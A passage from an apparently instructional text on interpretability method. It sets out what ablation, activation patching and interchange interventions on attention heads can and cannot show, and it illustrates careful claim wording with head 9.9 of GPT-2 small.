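| The head's output differs between two inputs | "responds to the difference between these inputs" | whether the head affects the answer |
| Zeroing the head changes the answer | "the behaviour depends on this head's output, with the rest of the model running" | whether the head carries information about the input, or zeroing it did general damage |
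| Patching the head from a matched input changes the answer | "mediates part of the effect of this change in the input" | what the head's output stands for |
| Interchange interventions match an algorithm, including on new kinds of input | "realises this variable of the algorithm, under this alignment" | whether another algorithm fits as well |
| No experiment on the head changes the answer | "had no effect in these tests" | whether the head matters on other inputs or when other components are off |

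Claiming that a head *represents* something requires more evidence. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria: the component carries the information, the system uses that information for the task, and the component can be wrong. Recording or probing tests the first criterion, and patching helps test the second. To test the third, a researcher could look for sentences in which the head's output has the value it normally has for a different input, and check whether the model makes the corresponding mistake.

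For head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, a suitable claim would be: "On sentences made from these templates, head 9.9 mediates part of the effect of the names on the model's preference for the indirect object over the subject." This specifies the inputs, the component, the change and the measured output, and changing any of them could make the claim false. The researcher can add that the head "belongs to the circuit" after defining the circuit as the set of components whose mediated effects exceed a stated size. Calling it a *Name Mover* Head is a stronger claim, which relies on Wang and colleagues' separate evidence that it copies names. Since other sets of components may pass the same tests, the researcher should write "a circuit" instead of "the circuit" unless a search for other such sets has found none.
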